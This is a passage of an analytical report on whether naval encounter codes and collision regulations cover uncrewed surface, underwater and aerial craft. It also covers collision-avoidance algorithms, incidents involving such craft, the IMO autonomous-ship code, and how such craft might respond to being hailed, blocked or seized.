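Singapore has tried to fill this gap with an underwater version of CUES. *Where Is Singapore's New Underwater Naval Protocol?*, by Parameswaran in The Diplomat, covers the effort. The navies do not appear to have adopted such a code. An obvious obstacle is that submarines depend on concealment, and a captain cannot agree on a safe distance from another submarine without revealing his own position. Many UUVs depend less on concealment. A survey glider that surfaces several times a day to transmit data could carry markings and a beacon without losing much, so navies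 might agree on rules for such craft more easily than on rules for submarines.

### Coast guards and maritime militia

CUES applies only to navies and binds them loosely, yet most incidents in the East and South China Seas involve civilian law-enforcement vessels and aircraft, according to *Code for unplanned encounters at sea and its practical limitations*. A coast guard ship that uses a water cannon or blocks a supply boat breaks no rule of the code. In 2015, Presidents Obama and Xi committed their governments to developing norms for coast guards, but six years later none existed.

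China's maritime militia, made up largely of fishing boats acting under state direction, is also outside the code. A trawler under the navy's exclusive control could in principle count as an auxiliary, but China can describe it as a private boat whose crew acted on its own, and another navy would struggle to prove otherwise.

This gap leaves uncrewed vessels badly exposed. A militia crew can put a net or a line on a small USV more easily than a frigate can, and with less embarrassment for its government. CUES also will not apply to USVs that a coast guard sends out to block foreign ships, even if they are identical to the navy's.

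### The US-Chinese agreements

The Military Maritime Consultative Agreement (MMCA) of 19 January 1998 is the oldest of the bilateral instruments. Under it, officers from the two sides meet to discuss safety at sea and in the air, but it sets no rules of conduct. *US-China Maritime Military Consultative Agreement (MMCA) 2024*, from Nghien cuu Bien Dong, a Vietnamese site about the South China Sea, calls the agreement non-binding. That may be too simple, because Pedrozo (2012), in *U.S.-China Incidents at Sea*, cites it from the US government's treaty series. The agreement is probably binding, but only as a commitment to hold talks.

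After Chinese vessels harassed the *Impeccable* in March 2009, the Federation of American Scientists called the agreement "evidently inadequate" in *Incidents at Sea* (2009) and hoped for an American-Chinese version of INCSEA. The US Navy was not interested. Pedrozo quotes a Chief of Naval Operations who, when asked whether the two countries needed such an agreement, replied, "We have one. It is called the rules of the road", meaning the collision regulations.

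The two defence ministries nevertheless signed a memorandum on rules of behaviour on 10 November 2014. The preamble to the *Memorandum of Understanding Regarding the Rules of Behavior* (Department of Defense, 2014) refers to "naval vessels and military aircraft" and builds on the collision regulations, the 1998 agreement and CUES. It also confirms that the collision regulations apply to all vessels flagged by either side, including naval ships.

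In September 2015 the ministries added an annex on encounters between aircraft (Department of Defense, *Memorandum of Understanding Regarding the Rules of Behavior*, 2015). Glaser (2015), in *Obama-Xi summit produces landmark deal to reduce dangerous military encounters*, welcomed it as completing the memorandum. The Diplomat's *US-China Military Agreements Dodge Deep Differences* (2015) was much more critical, noting that crews need to follow the underlying rules only "to the extent practicable when compatible with mission requirements". That exception is large enough that a fighter pilot whose mission is to drive a surveillance aircraft away can claim that the mission required a close pass.

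It is unclear whether the memorandum covers uncrewed craft. A USV might qualify as a naval vessel by the same reasoning as under CUES, and the CUES definition supports counting a UAV as a military aircraft. But CNAS recommends amending the US-Chinese agreements to cover uncrewed systems, which suggests that they don't clearly do so already. If a Chinese pilot harassed a Triton, the United States could cite the memorandum, but China would have grounds to dispute that it applied.

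### Where the talks stand

China suspended the MMCA talks in August 2022 after Nancy Pelosi, then Speaker of the US House of Representatives, visited Taiwan. By contrast, INCSEA's annual review went ahead in 1980 despite the Soviet invasion of Afghanistan. CNAS thinks China treats military contacts as a reward for American behaviour it likes, although they are most useful when relations are bad.

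The talks had resumed by 2024 and have been regular since. The two sides met in Honolulu in November 2025 (U.S. Indo-Pacific Command, 2025) and again on 28 and 29 May 2026 (U.S. Indo-Pacific Command, 2026). The US Coast Guard attended both sessions, so the two sides could at least discuss coast guards.

The most recent session took place in Shanghai from 18 to 20 November 2026. The delegations reviewed how both sides had carried out the 2014 memorandum over the year and discussed topics for 2027, according to China Military Online's *China, US hold annual session of 2026 Military Maritime Consultative Agreement* (2026). The announcement does not mention uncrewed craft.

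A separate working group on crisis communication held its fourth meeting in Washington on 2 and 3 November. *China, US hold military maritime safety talks in Shanghai* (2026), from the Chinese state-run newspaper Global Times, links the Shanghai session to a meeting in Shenzhen on 19 November, where Presidents Trump and Xi agreed to draw up an action plan for a stable relationship. The political conditions for adding uncrewed craft to the agenda are therefore better than in 2022, but the talks still depend on those conditions.

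### The Southeast Asian air guidelines

The clearest wording on uncrewed aircraft is in the voluntary guidelines that the defence ministers of the Association of Southeast Asian Nations (ASEAN) adopted in Singapore on 19 October 2018. A footnote in ADMM's *2018 Guidelines for Air Military Encounters* (2018) defines military aircraft as "manned and unmanned" aircraft "of militaries". This definition covers air force UAVs, such as the Reaper, as well as naval ones.

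The guidelines ask crews to communicate actively and to give their identity and other information that affects flight safety. They advise pilots against approaching at an uncontrolled closing speed, restricting another aircraft's ability to manoeuvre safely, interfering with take-offs and landings, simulating attacks, firing objects towards another aircraft or using lasers harmfully. Like CUES, they set no minimum distance.

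The guidelines' scope is confusing because the main text applies to "unintentional encounters" over the high seas, yet an annex contains advice for pilots who intentionally approach another aircraft to identify or escort it. China could also argue that the reference to the high seas excludes EEZs, where most interceptions near China happen.

The guidelines also rely on a pilot's judgment. They make the aircraft's commander responsible for deciding whether another aircraft is a threat, and suggest asking nearby aircraft or air traffic services. A remote operator with a working link can do that. An autonomous UAV that has lost contact would need instructions in advance, which the guidelines don't provide.

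Other countries may use them too. The day after they were adopted, the American and Chinese defence ministers and six other regional counterparts gave them "broad endorsement", according to South China Morning Post's *China, US defence chiefs agree to Asean rules on encounters between warplanes*. At sea, the ASEAN ministers rely on CUES, which they had agreed to "practice and observe", as ADMM's *2019 ASEAN Defence Ministers' Meeting Guidelines for Maritime Interaction* (2019) states.

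### Have the codes worked?

One good example of CUES in use is a meeting between the American warship *Fort Worth* and a Chinese warship in the South China Sea. Admiral Michelle Howard of the US Navy said in 2015 that the two navies had agreed beforehand to use CUES and that the crews handled the encounter professionally, according to U.S. Indo-Pacific Command. This was an easy case for CUES because neither ship seems to have been trying to make the other move.

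Later that year, American officials made the broader claim that the codes had helped prevent any repeat of two severe incidents, Marine Link reported. In December 2013 the cruiser *Cowpens* had swerved to avoid a Chinese ship. In August 2014 a Chinese fighter had come within 9 metres of a US Navy aircraft, according to the American account in The Japan Times' *Despite agreements, risks linger U.S.-China naval mishaps* (2015). But the fighter incident happened four months after both navies had approved CUES, and a year or so without a repeat is too short to prove much.

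The memorandum was in force when risky Chinese intercepts surged before late 2023, and during the bow-crossing in the Taiwan Strait in June 2023. It was also in force when such intercepts became less common, so its text cannot explain the rise or the fall. Chinese policy is a better explanation.

China and Japan both belong to the forum that approved CUES, but its definition is so narrow that, on a strict reading, the code did not apply to the radar incident of December 2025, because the Japanese F-15s belong to an air force. The ASEAN guidelines cover air force jets but do not mention fire-control radar, though one could call the illumination a simulated attack.

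Sceptics say such codes help only when both sides already want to avoid a collision. CNAS largely agrees, and doubts that an agreement would have prevented the Russian harassment that brought down the Reaper in 2023. It also warns that a breach can itself become a reason to retaliate. But it cites one code that may have limited a conflict. India and China had agreed to restrict weapons along their disputed border, and when their troops clashed in 2020, they fought with fists and clubs instead of firearms.

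As with INCSEA, the sceptics' argument is stronger for cases of deliberate pressure than for mishaps. A shared vocabulary could still help when a USV misreads a signal or loses its link, but both sides first have to agree that the rules apply to the USV.

### Which craft each instrument covers

The table leaves out the 1998 agreement because that agreement has no rules of conduct and either side can raise any craft in the talks. "Arguably" means a reasonable reading of the text covers the craft, but the other side could dispute that reading.

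| Instrument | USV | UUV | UAV |
|---|---|---|---|
| INCSEA (1972) | Arguably covered, if it is a naval auxiliary | Not covered, with possible exceptions for large vehicles | Not covered |
| CUES (2014) | Arguably covered, if it is a naval auxiliary | Arguably covered, but with no rules for submerged encounters | Covered if naval |
| US-Chinese memorandum (2014) | Arguably covered, if it is a naval vessel | Arguably covered, on a weaker argument | Arguably covered |
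| US-Chinese air-to-air annex (2015) | Not covered | Not covered | Arguably covered |
| ASEAN air guidelines (2018) | Not covered | Not covered | Covered |

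## Can an autonomous vessel obey the collision regulations?

INCSEA, CUES and the US-Chinese memorandum all rely on the 1972 collision regulations (COLREGs). These almost certainly bind a large USV, though perhaps not a small sensor platform. They mostly do not apply to vehicles that stay submerged, according to the National Academies' *Leveraging Unmanned Systems for Coast Guard Missions* (2020).

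Software can already follow the steering rules when two vessels meet in open water and both behave normally. It has more difficulty when the rules rely on a sailor's judgement or several vessels meet at once. People also break these rules. The *Review of Explainable Decision Support and Adaptive Human-Machine Interfaces for Automation Transparency* (2025) cites an analysis of 513 reported collisions in which violations of the collision regulations were the largest contributing factor.

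### Seamanship, look-out and early action

Rule 2, as printed in NOAA's *International & U.S. Inland Navigation Rules*, holds owners, masters and crews responsible for neglecting any precaution required by "the ordinary practice of seamen". Under the same rule, a vessel may have to depart from the other rules to avoid immediate danger. Following the steering rules exactly is therefore no defence if a competent sailor would have acted differently.

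Good seamanship has no agreed definition, so programmers have little to work from. In *The Application of COLREGs by Autonomous and Unmanned Vessels*, Margat and Stadermann describe a survey in which seafarers' views of it varied with their age, job and type of ship. Margat and Stadermann also find that researchers who write collision-avoidance software tend to select the more precise rules and leave seamanship aside.

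Rule 5 requires a proper look-out "by sight and hearing" and by all other available means. Lawyers generally agree that cameras and microphones can meet this requirement, though some think the text needs an amendment first. The task is harder in practice if a person ashore keeps the look-out. Margat and Stadermann cite an estimate that video good enough to detect objects 5 km away would need about 150 megabits a second, which they considered beyond any satellite link. A vessel that recognises objects itself need not send all the video, but its software must then be good enough to serve as the look-out. At night, for example, the software must follow a light while the hull pitches and rolls, and must not mistake one flashing buoy for several.

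Rule 6 requires a vessel to keep to a speed at which it can avoid a collision and stop in time. Among other factors, it must consider that radar may not detect small vessels, which include many USVs, at an adequate range. Under Rule 7, a risk of collision exists if the compass bearing of an approaching vessel does not change appreciably, and a vessel in any doubt must assume that the risk exists. The rule also forbids assumptions based on "scanty information, especially scanty radar information". Avoiding action under Rule 8 should be positive, taken in ample time and large enough for the other vessel to notice by eye or on radar. A series of small changes of course or speed is bad practice because the other crew may not notice them.

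### Who gives way

Rules 13 to 15 sort encounters between vessels in sight of each other into three types:

- **Overtaking (Rule 13).** A vessel is overtaking if it comes up from more than 22.5 degrees behind the other's beam, the line straight out to the side. It keeps clear until it is finally past.
- **Head-on (Rule 14).** When two power-driven vessels meet on opposite or nearly opposite courses, both turn to starboard (right) and pass port side to port side.
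- **Crossing (Rule 15).** When the courses of two power-driven vessels cross, the one that has the other on its starboard side gives way, and avoids passing ahead of the other if it can.

The give-way vessel must take "early and substantial" action under Rule 16. Under Rule 17, the stand-on vessel must at first hold its course and speed. It may manoeuvre once it becomes apparent that the other vessel is not giving way, and it must manoeuvre once the other vessel can no longer prevent a collision alone. If it manoeuvres before it has to in a crossing, it should avoid turning to port for a vessel on its own port side.

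Rule 18 ranks vessels by how freely they can move. A power-driven vessel keeps clear of sailing vessels, of vessels fishing, and of vessels that cannot manoeuvre normally because of their work, such as a carrier launching aircraft or a ship taking on supplies. A USV therefore has to recognise what another ship is doing as well as where it is going. The ranking can also favour uncrewed craft, since a destroyer should normally keep clear of a wind-driven Saildrone if the Saildrone counts as a vessel.

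In fog or heavy rain, Rule 19 applies to vessels that are not in sight of each other, and neither is the stand-on vessel. Both must slow to a safe speed, and one that detects the other by radar alone must take avoiding action in ample time if a close-quarters situation is developing. Under the COLREGs, vessels are in sight only when one can observe the other visually. A USV with an infrared camera that sees further through haze than a human eye might apply the crossing rule while the ship it meets applies Rule 19.

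### From words to numbers

The 22.5 degrees that define overtaking are an exception. Most of the steering rules have no figures, and a program needs them.

| Wording in the rules | What the software needs |
|---|---|
| "Risk of collision" (Rule 7) | Limits on passing distance and time that trigger action |
| "Ample time" (Rule 8), "early" (Rule 16) | A deadline for starting the manoeuvre |
| "Readily apparent" (Rule 8), "substantial" (Rule 16) | A minimum change of course or speed |
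| "Safe distance" (Rule 8) | A minimum passing distance, which may depend on the size and speed of both vessels |
| "Nearly reciprocal courses" (Rule 14) | An angle that separates head-on from crossing encounters |
| "As soon as it becomes apparent" that the other is not giving way (Rule 17) | A time or distance at which the stand-on vessel may act |
| "Immediate danger" (Rule 2) | A condition for breaking another rule |

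Designers use different angles to define a head-on encounter. *COLREGs Compliant Collision Avoidance and Grounding Prevention for Autonomous Marine Navigation* (Patil, Sudharsan and colleagues, 2026) uses 5 degrees on each side of the bow and reports that earlier studies used either 5 or 15. Two USVs with different settings could therefore classify the same encounter under different rules, and neither would clearly have broken the COLREGs.

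Sharp thresholds also make a vessel change its behaviour abruptly over a difference of one degree. One remedy is fuzzy logic, which replaces yes-or-no conditions with ones that can be partly true. The review that cites the 513 collisions describes a system that uses distance, relative speed and manoeuvrability to give advice such as "slightly adjust" or "strongly avoid". The designers still have to decide where "slightly" becomes "strongly". *Navigational Safety of Marine Surface Vehicles in Restricted Visibility* (2026) finds that it is still difficult to convert rules that depend on context into computable conditions, particularly when several vessels interact or the sensors miss something.

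### A crossing, worked through

Most avoidance programs begin with two quantities. The closest point of approach (CPA) is the smallest distance the two vessels will reach if neither manoeuvres, and the time to closest point of approach (TCPA) is how long they will take to reach it. Let **r** be the other ship's position relative to the USV and **v** its velocity relative to the USV. After a time *t* the separation is |**r** + **v***t*|, and setting the derivative of its square to zero gives the moment when it is smallest:

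TCPA = −(**r** · **v**) / |**v**|²

CPA = |**r** + **v** × TCPA|

A negative TCPA means that the vessels have already passed their closest point.

Suppose a USV is heading north at 10 knots. A ship 3 nautical miles away, on a bearing of 045° (north-east), is heading west at 10 knots. With east as the first coordinate and north as the second, **r** is (2.12, 2.12) miles. The ship's velocity is (−10, 0) knots and the USV's is (0, 10), so **v** is (−10, −10). The dot product **r** · **v** is −42.4 and |**v**|² is 200, which gives a TCPA of 0.212 hours, or about 12.7 minutes. The CPA is zero, so the vessels will collide. A human look-out would reach the same conclusion without arithmetic, because the ship looks larger as it approaches but its bearing stays at 045°.

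The ship is on the USV's starboard side, so the USV must give way. This table shows what different manoeuvres achieve, ignoring the time the USV takes to turn.

| The USV's action | CPA (nautical miles) | Time from now to closest point |
|---|---|---|
| Holds course and speed | 0 | 12.7 minutes |
| Turns 10° to starboard at once | 0.26 | 11.7 minutes |
| Turns 60° to starboard at once | 1.5 | 8.1 minutes |
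| Turns 60° to starboard when the ship is 1 mile away | 0.5 | 11.2 minutes |

The immediate 60-degree turn satisfies Rules 8, 15 and 16. The ship's crew can easily see the turn, the vessels pass port to port, and the USV crosses the ship's track well behind it. The 10-degree turn avoids a collision in theory, but the crew might not notice it, and a passing distance of half a kilometre leaves little room for error. Waiting about eight and a half minutes before making the 60-degree turn cuts the passing distance by two-thirds.

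All these figures assume that the other ship holds its course and speed.

### Four ways to choose a manoeuvre

The velocity obstacle method uses the positions, velocities and sizes of the vessels to work out which of the USV's possible velocities would lead to a collision. It treats the USV as a point, enlarges the other ship to compensate, and rules out every velocity that would carry the point into the enlarged ship if both vessels held their velocity. The program then picks the permitted velocity closest to the USV's planned one. Patil and colleagues add a constraint that forces a turn to the side the COLREGs require, and rule out more velocities to allow for errors in the other ship's measured position and speed. In their simulations, a USV travelling at 10 metres a second kept at least 552 metres from an oncoming ship, and at least 597 metres from the nearest vessel when it met one ship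 head-on and another crossing. Each calculation took less than 6 milliseconds. The method's weakness is that it assumes constant velocity, so its last answer becomes wrong when a ship turns or speeds up. Patil and colleagues' program recalculates ten times a second, but this helps only if the USV still has room to respond.

**Model predictive control** also gives the program a model of how its own vessel responds to rudder and engine, and a forecast of where other vessels will go. The program tries out possible sequences of commands over the next few minutes, scores each for safety, rule-following and progress, carries out the first step of the best one, then repeats the process. This suits heavy vessels, which keep moving in the old direction for some time after the rudder turns. Patil and colleagues note that the computing load can grow considerably with more traffic and a longer forecast.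 A bad forecast of another captain's behaviour also produces a bad plan, even if the program models its own vessel accurately.

**Multi-objective optimisation.** A USV may have to balance avoiding a collision, obeying several rules and staying on its route. The usual approach gives each aim a weight and adds up the scores. In *Auditable and Deployable Multi-Agent Motion Planning via Posetal Games from Legal Guidelines*, Lercher, Mahesh and colleagues (2026) object that changing one weight can alter a vessel's behaviour in ways that are hard to predict. They rank the aims instead, so gains on a lower-ranked aim cannot make up for breaking a higher-ranked rule, and they leave two aims unranked relative to each other where the law does not establish which matters more. For example, a vessel that one ship is overtaking while another crosses from starboard must hold its course for the first and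 turn for the second. The COLREGs deal with pairs of vessels and do not specify which duty to break. In seven test encounters with two to four vessels, the researchers could show that every rule violation was either forced by a conflict between legal requirements or unavoidable with the manoeuvres available. Seven encounters is a small test, and someone still has to choose the ranking wherever the law is incomplete.

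**Reinforcement learning** trains a program in a simulator, rewarding good outcomes, until it has a policy that turns observations into steering commands. The policy can learn to handle traffic too complicated for hand-written rules. *Falsification-driven reinforcement learning for maritime motion planning* (2025) describes a method that searches for situations in which the vessel breaks the rules and trains the policy on them. In its version of the give-way rules, the vessel must manoeuvre within a set time and remove the risk of collision within twice that time. *Sim2Sea* (2026) deals with the difficulty of transferring a policy from the simulator to a real vessel in congested waters. Patil and colleagues object that learned policies need a lot of training data and are hard to inspect. A policy trained among ships that try to avoid the vessel may also have learned nothing useful about handling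 a ship that does not.

These methods overlap. For example, designers often use velocity obstacles to define rewards in reinforcement learning, and model predictive control usually optimises several aims at once. For encounters with a foreign navy, there is a strong case for a method whose decisions people can reconstruct, because the owner may have to explain a near-collision to the other government within days.

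### Experience at sea

The US Navy's early evidence came from long voyages. Its prototype *Sea Hunter* navigated autonomously from California to Hawaii, and a USV from the Ghost Fleet Overlord programme made a 1,400-mile round trip from the Gulf Coast to Norfolk, Virginia, following the COLREGs among commercial traffic. The National Academies cite both voyages and several developers' claims that their software can comply with the COLREGs, but say they neither requested nor assessed the data behind those claims.

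These voyages show that the vessels can stay at sea and navigate for long periods. They are weaker evidence that the vessels can avoid collisions, because a vessel can cross much of the Pacific without meeting many ships at close range. The number of close crossings, and what the vessel did in each, would be a better measure of that ability than distance travelled.

The US Navy tested uncrewed systems from seven companies at sea in the summer of 2026, according to The Maritime Executive's *Prototype Warfare* (2026). The navy then ordered 30 medium USVs in September. Seck (2026), in *US Navy wants more visible role for drone boats as one deploys*, covers the navy's plans for these vessels during Seahawk's first deployment. Seahawk should come closer to foreign warships when sailing with a carrier group than it would on a test range.

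Smaller and simpler craft have done worse. On 10 August 2024, a 45-foot motor yacht on Lake Erie ran into a 15.7-foot USV belonging to the US weather and ocean agency NOAA, and the USV jammed in one of its propellers. One person suffered a minor injury. The USV was holding position by returning to preset points whenever it drifted more than 150 feet away. Only about a foot of its hull showed above the water. It could not sound a warning, and the yacht was unlikely to detect it by radar or by AIS, the transponder signals that ships broadcast.

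A pilot ashore was monitoring the USV only passively, and the USV could not assess or avoid traffic by itself. The US National Transportation Safety Board found that it effectively had no proper look-out (Schuler, 2026, *NTSB Calls for New Rules for Uncrewed Vessels After Lake Erie Collision*). The board called for national standards on how visible USVs must be and how well they must avoid collisions. We can learn little about advanced avoidance software from the accident, because this USV had none. But a navy could make the same mistake by putting a simple sensor craft in a busy strait with one inattentive operator.

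### What the other crew sees

*Collision Regulations and autonomous maritime vessels*, published by CHIRP Maritime, which collects confidential incident reports from seafarers, describes a large ship's encounter with two small uncrewed vessels in the North Atlantic. The ship detected both on radar and AIS from 7 miles away, but its crew found them hard to see even in mild conditions. The first was directly ahead, and its closest point of approach was about half a mile.

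About 45 minutes later, the ship met a second uncrewed vessel, which seemed to be drifting. It would have passed 0.2 miles off the ship's starboard side, so the ship turned to port to increase the distance to between 0.4 and 0.5 miles. As the ship approached, the uncrewed vessel sped up to about 5 knots and began to cross the ship's bow at close range, so the ship had to turn again immediately.

The uncrewed vessel was not obviously required to give way. It was crossing from the ship's starboard side, so under Rule 15 the ship would normally keep clear. But a stand-on vessel must hold its speed, and this one had just sped up. The ship had turned to port to give the uncrewed vessel more room, but the vessel was now heading towards that side. The crew's CPA was probably correct for a drifting object, but it became useless once the object started moving under power.

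This is one anonymous report, and it does not include the operator's account. The uncrewed vessel may have been starting the next leg of a survey, or a remote operator may have been trying to move it out of the way. The crew could not tell which. CHIRP advises crews to call an uncrewed vessel by radio if they are unsure what it will do, even if this feels odd, and not to pass closer just because it is small. It also says the vessel should broadcast its position on AIS and someone should answer the radio. If a naval USV keeps AIS off, as warships often do, other crews have even less information.

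### The 2026 code for autonomous ships

In May 2026 the International Maritime Organization (IMO), the UN's shipping agency, adopted the first global code for autonomous and remotely operated ships. The Maritime Autonomous Surface Ships (MASS) Code took effect on 1 July 2026 but is not mandatory. It covers design, approval, navigation, communication links and remote control centres. The master has overall responsibility for the ship at all times, even from ashore, according to IMO's *New international framework will regulate ships* (2026).

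IMO's *International Code of Safety for Maritime Autonomous Surface Ships (MASS Code)* (2026) applies to cargo ships, and the U.S. Coast Guard's *Adoption of the International Code* (2026) gives the lower limit as 500 gross tonnage. IMO invites governments to apply the Code to smaller cargo ships as far as practicable. The Code expressly excludes warships, naval auxiliaries and other government ships on non-commercial service. It therefore covers almost none of the craft that navies use, including the small survey vessels they hire from contractors.

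Navies could still borrow from the Code. It requires designers to define a ship's operational envelope, meaning the conditions in which it can operate, and a "fallback state" that the ship enters when it can no longer stay within that envelope. The fallback state is broader than lost-link behaviour because it also covers failed sensors and bad weather.

The Code leaves the COLREGs as they are. Margat and Stadermann report that an earlier IMO review found that fully autonomous ships would require amendments, because of problems with terminology, lights, sound signals and the role of the master. But the marine insurers' association IUMI reports in its *Policy Agenda* (2025) that by November 2025 IMO members had agreed in principle that no amendment was needed at this stage. The advantage of keeping one set of rules is that a crew meeting a USV can tell who gives way without knowing that it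 is uncrewed. The drawback is that terms such as "ample time" remain undefined, and each designer will keep choosing numbers for them.

IMO plans to adopt a mandatory code by July 2030, to take effect in January 2032. Its *Report of the Maritime Safety Committee on Its 111th Session* records that several delegations thought this timeline unrealistic and suggested 2036. Schuler (2026) notes in *IMO Adopts First-Ever Global Rules for Autonomous Ships* that unresolved questions from earlier work include the duties of remote operators and liability for decisions made by software.

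### When the other ship wants to get in the way

The COLREGs allow for incompetence and mechanical failure, but they assume that both vessels are trying to avoid a collision. A ship trying to obstruct a USV can use the rules against it.

In the worked crossing, the USV turned 60 degrees to starboard, which increased the CPA to 1.5 miles. If the ship immediately turns 60 degrees to port, onto a heading of 210°, the CPA falls back to zero and the vessels are about 9.3 minutes from collision. The ship has broken Rule 17, which required it to hold its course, but the USV still has to avoid it.

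The USV's software may now make things worse. The ship is 15 degrees to the left of the USV's bow. If the software classifies the encounter afresh, with a 5-degree limit for head-on meetings, it will treat it as a crossing in which the other ship must give way, and will hold course towards the collision until its Rule 17 threshold lets it act. If the software instead retains its original duty, the USV will turn away again, and the ship can respond again. A faster ship that keeps approaching from starboard can steadily push the USV off its route this way.

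Crewed ships give way to such pressure too, as the cruiser *Cowpens* did in 2013, but a captain will soon recognise it. Lercher and colleagues propose a method that uses only public information and, in every case they tested, could identify vessels that departed from the agreed behaviour. This would help a USV recognise an obstructive ship and give its owner a record for a complaint, but the COLREGs do not say how a vessel should respond to deliberate blocking.

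Several small boats could obstruct a USV more effectively than one large ship. The program that Patil and colleagues describe stops its own vessel when the vessels around it leave no safe velocity. That is sensible in a crowded harbour, where the other boats will move on. At sea, a few militia boats could exploit this behaviour to stop a USV without touching it, and a stationary USV is much easier to get a line onto.

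## What should an uncrewed craft do when it is hailed, shadowed, blocked or grabbed?

The collision regulations set out how a USV should keep clear of another ship, but not how it should answer a foreign warship that asks what it is doing, or react when sailors get a rope onto it. A crew can decide these things at the time, but the owner of an uncrewed craft has to decide them beforehand or keep a person ready to take over.

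### Showing who owns the craft

The cheapest measure is to paint a flag, a hull number and the operator's radio channel where a boat crew will see them. These markings weaken the excuse, used by both China and Iran, that the craft was an unclaimed hazard. Lights serve the same purpose at night and help other ships avoid the craft.

AIS broadcasts are more controversial because they give the craft's identity, position and course to everyone in radio range. A rival can use them to learn a patrol pattern or choose where to wait to seize the craft. But a public track also helps the owner in a dispute, because outsiders could check claims about the craft's position against AIS records. In September 2022, for example, Iran said it had removed two Saildrones from a shipping lane, while the US Navy said they had been at least four nautical miles from the nearest lane, according to Seapower's *5th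 Fleet Ships Free Saildrone USVs from Iranian Navy Ship*.

A reasonable compromise is to keep AIS off until another ship comes within a few miles. By then the other ship has probably detected the craft, so the broadcast gives away less. But the owner of a craft small enough to escape notice may prefer to risk staying silent.

CNAS distinguishes facts about an uncrewed craft that a rival can check from those it can't. Another crew can see markings and lights, and can compare an AIS position with its own radar. It cannot readily check whether a person or a program is steering, whether a contractor is running the craft for a navy, or how the craft will respond to an attack. Other crews would therefore have to take a special light for autonomous operation on trust. The light would also be imprecise, because the European Defence Agency's *Best Practice Guide for Unmanned Maritime Systems Handling,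 Operations, Design and Regulations* (2022) lists five methods of control: operated, directed, delegated, monitored and autonomous.

A crew may know whose craft it is facing without knowing whether it is dangerous. In June 2026, during the war with Iran, an American Corsair, a USV about seven metres long, rescued two US Army aviators from the sea off Oman. On 12 July three Corsairs attacked the Bandar Abbas naval base on one-way missions, gCaptain (2026) reported. A Corsair can carry up to 1,000 pounds (450 kg), and another crew may not be able to see what the load is. Similarly, when drones entered Polish airspace in September 2025, Poland could not know whether they were armed until they hit something, as the European Policy Centre's *Shooting Down an Enemy Aircraft is Far from Simple Under International Law* points out.

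### Answering a hail

When the link works, the best option is to relay the call to an operator, who can answer follow-up questions and agree on a manoeuvre. But Shugart warns that uncrewed craft may not have radios that work on the usual frequencies.

A recorded message is a useful backup because it works even if the satellite link is down. It can state who owns the craft, that no one is aboard, and how to reach the operator. But the message will sound evasive if the craft repeats it in reply to three different questions.

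Some missions justify not answering a hail, because a reply confirms that the craft is there and gives the other side a transmission to trace. But a crew that gets no answer has one more reason to suspect an attack.

A force can warn the military that operates the craft instead of hailing the craft itself. In October 2023, after Turkish drones had bombed Kurdish forces near American troops in Syria, an armed Turkish drone flew back towards the Americans. US forces made about a dozen calls to Turkish military officials, gave their location and said they would act in self-defence if the drone did not leave. After about ten minutes an F-16 shot it down within 550 yards (500 metres) of the troops. William Biggerstaff, a US officer who teaches the law of armed conflict, describes the case in the Lieber Institute's *The U.S. Turkish Drone Shootdown Over Syria and the Jus Ad Bellum* (2023). The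 Pentagon later said it had no indication that Turkey had meant to hit the Americans. Both countries were fighting in Syria, though not each other, so the troops had more reason to fear an attack than most crews in peacetime. Still, a telephone line between headquarters helps only if the person who answers can redirect the craft within minutes.

A hail may also be a call for help. Fletcher and colleagues report that the United States considers uncrewed vessels still bound by the duty to assist people in distress, while other states argue that such vessels are unable to assist. Under a British industry code, operators should do their best to inform the rescue authorities. Any USV with a working link can do at least that, and some can do more, as the Corsair rescue shows.

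### Being shadowed

A craft that another ship is following should normally hold a steady course and speed because, as with an intercepted UAV, predictable movement is safest. This also shows that its owner will not give up lawful operations just because someone is watching. But it lets the shadowing ship study the craft for hours and record its transmissions. The operator can limit this by switching off sensors and radios that the craft does not need for safety.

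Withdrawal makes sense if the mission is secret, if the craft is approaching waters where it has no right to be, or if no friendly ship could reach it in time to prevent a seizure. But a craft that always withdraws lets a rival clear an area by sending one patrol boat. Whether to withdraw is partly a political decision, so a person should make it. The software can hold the course in the meantime.

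### Being blocked or rammed

An uncrewed craft still has to avoid colliding with a vessel that deliberately blocks it, even though a rival can exploit both stopping and turning away. Stopping is usually safer than turning away for people nearby.

Holding course is the most dangerous option. A captain might do it to call a bluff, but a small USV running straight at a warship looks like the explosive boats that have attacked ships in the Black Sea. The warship's crew might open fire before finding out that the USV wasn't attacking.

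One workable rule is for the craft to give way once or twice as the COLREGs require, and then leave by a route its owner chose in advance, preferably towards a friendly ship. The rival can still end the patrol but has less control over where the craft goes. If that route is blocked too, the craft should stop and alert its operator. After a ramming, it should report the damage and save its recordings. Ramming back would endanger the other crew and make it harder to show who started it.

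### Being seized

Once sailors have a line on the craft, it should generally stop its propeller and stay passive. The European Defence Agency lists injury to people boarding an uncrewed vessel as a risk, along with theft and unexpected remote activation. An operator who restarts the engine to break free could maim someone in the water, and the owner would then have to answer for the injury instead of protesting the theft.

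The craft should also raise the alarm, because a quick response has worked before. According to gCaptain's *Iran Busted Trying to Steal U.S. Navy Sea Drone*, an American patrol ship was operating nearby when Iranians began towing a Saildrone in August 2022. The Iranians dropped the towline and left about four hours later. A navy that wants its craft back therefore has to decide before the patrol how far away the nearest crewed ship can be.

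The simplest way to protect data is to carry nothing valuable. According to an AFP report carried by TRENDS MENA, the US Navy said the Saildrone used commercially available technology and stored no sensitive or classified information. Some missions need more protection. The US Department of Defense directive *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023) requires protection against tampering appropriate to the harm outsiders could cause by interfering, but it covers only weapon systems, not unarmed craft such as the Saildrones. A craft that can make its data unreadable should first send out its video and position log, which the owner will need for a protest.

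Under the 2014 US-Chinese memorandum, the two sides should not board or salvage each other's military vessels without explicit consent. Shugart reads its definitions as excluding uncrewed warships, so the rule may not cover the vessels for which navies need it most.

### Losing the link

A craft that loses its link may not be able to tell whether the cause is a broken antenna or a rival's jammer, so its lost-link behaviour has to work in both cases.

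| Option | Advantage | Drawback |
|---|---|---|
| Loiter in a set area | The owner knows where to look, and the link may come back | A rival also knows where to look |
| Return to a ship or base | The owner gets the craft back | It may lead a rival to the ship, or cross waters where it has no right to be |
| Stop | The craft poses little threat to anyone | It drifts, and is easy to seize |
| Continue the mission | Jamming achieves less | Nobody can correct a mistake or answer a hail |

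An uncrewed craft that stops can drift into foreign waters. The underwater drone that Iran took in September 2026 had broken down completely, and American officials said it might have drifted into Iranian waters, according to Marine Insight's *Iran Says It Captured U.S. Military’s Most Modern Unmanned Submarine*. A half-knot current carries an object 12 nautical miles in a day, the full width of a territorial sea.

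A better plan for most surface craft is to continue on a safe course for a few minutes in case the outage is brief, then go to a meeting point away from both the coast and the mother ship, avoiding collisions throughout. The owner has to change the meeting point from time to time, or a rival could jam a craft and wait for it there.

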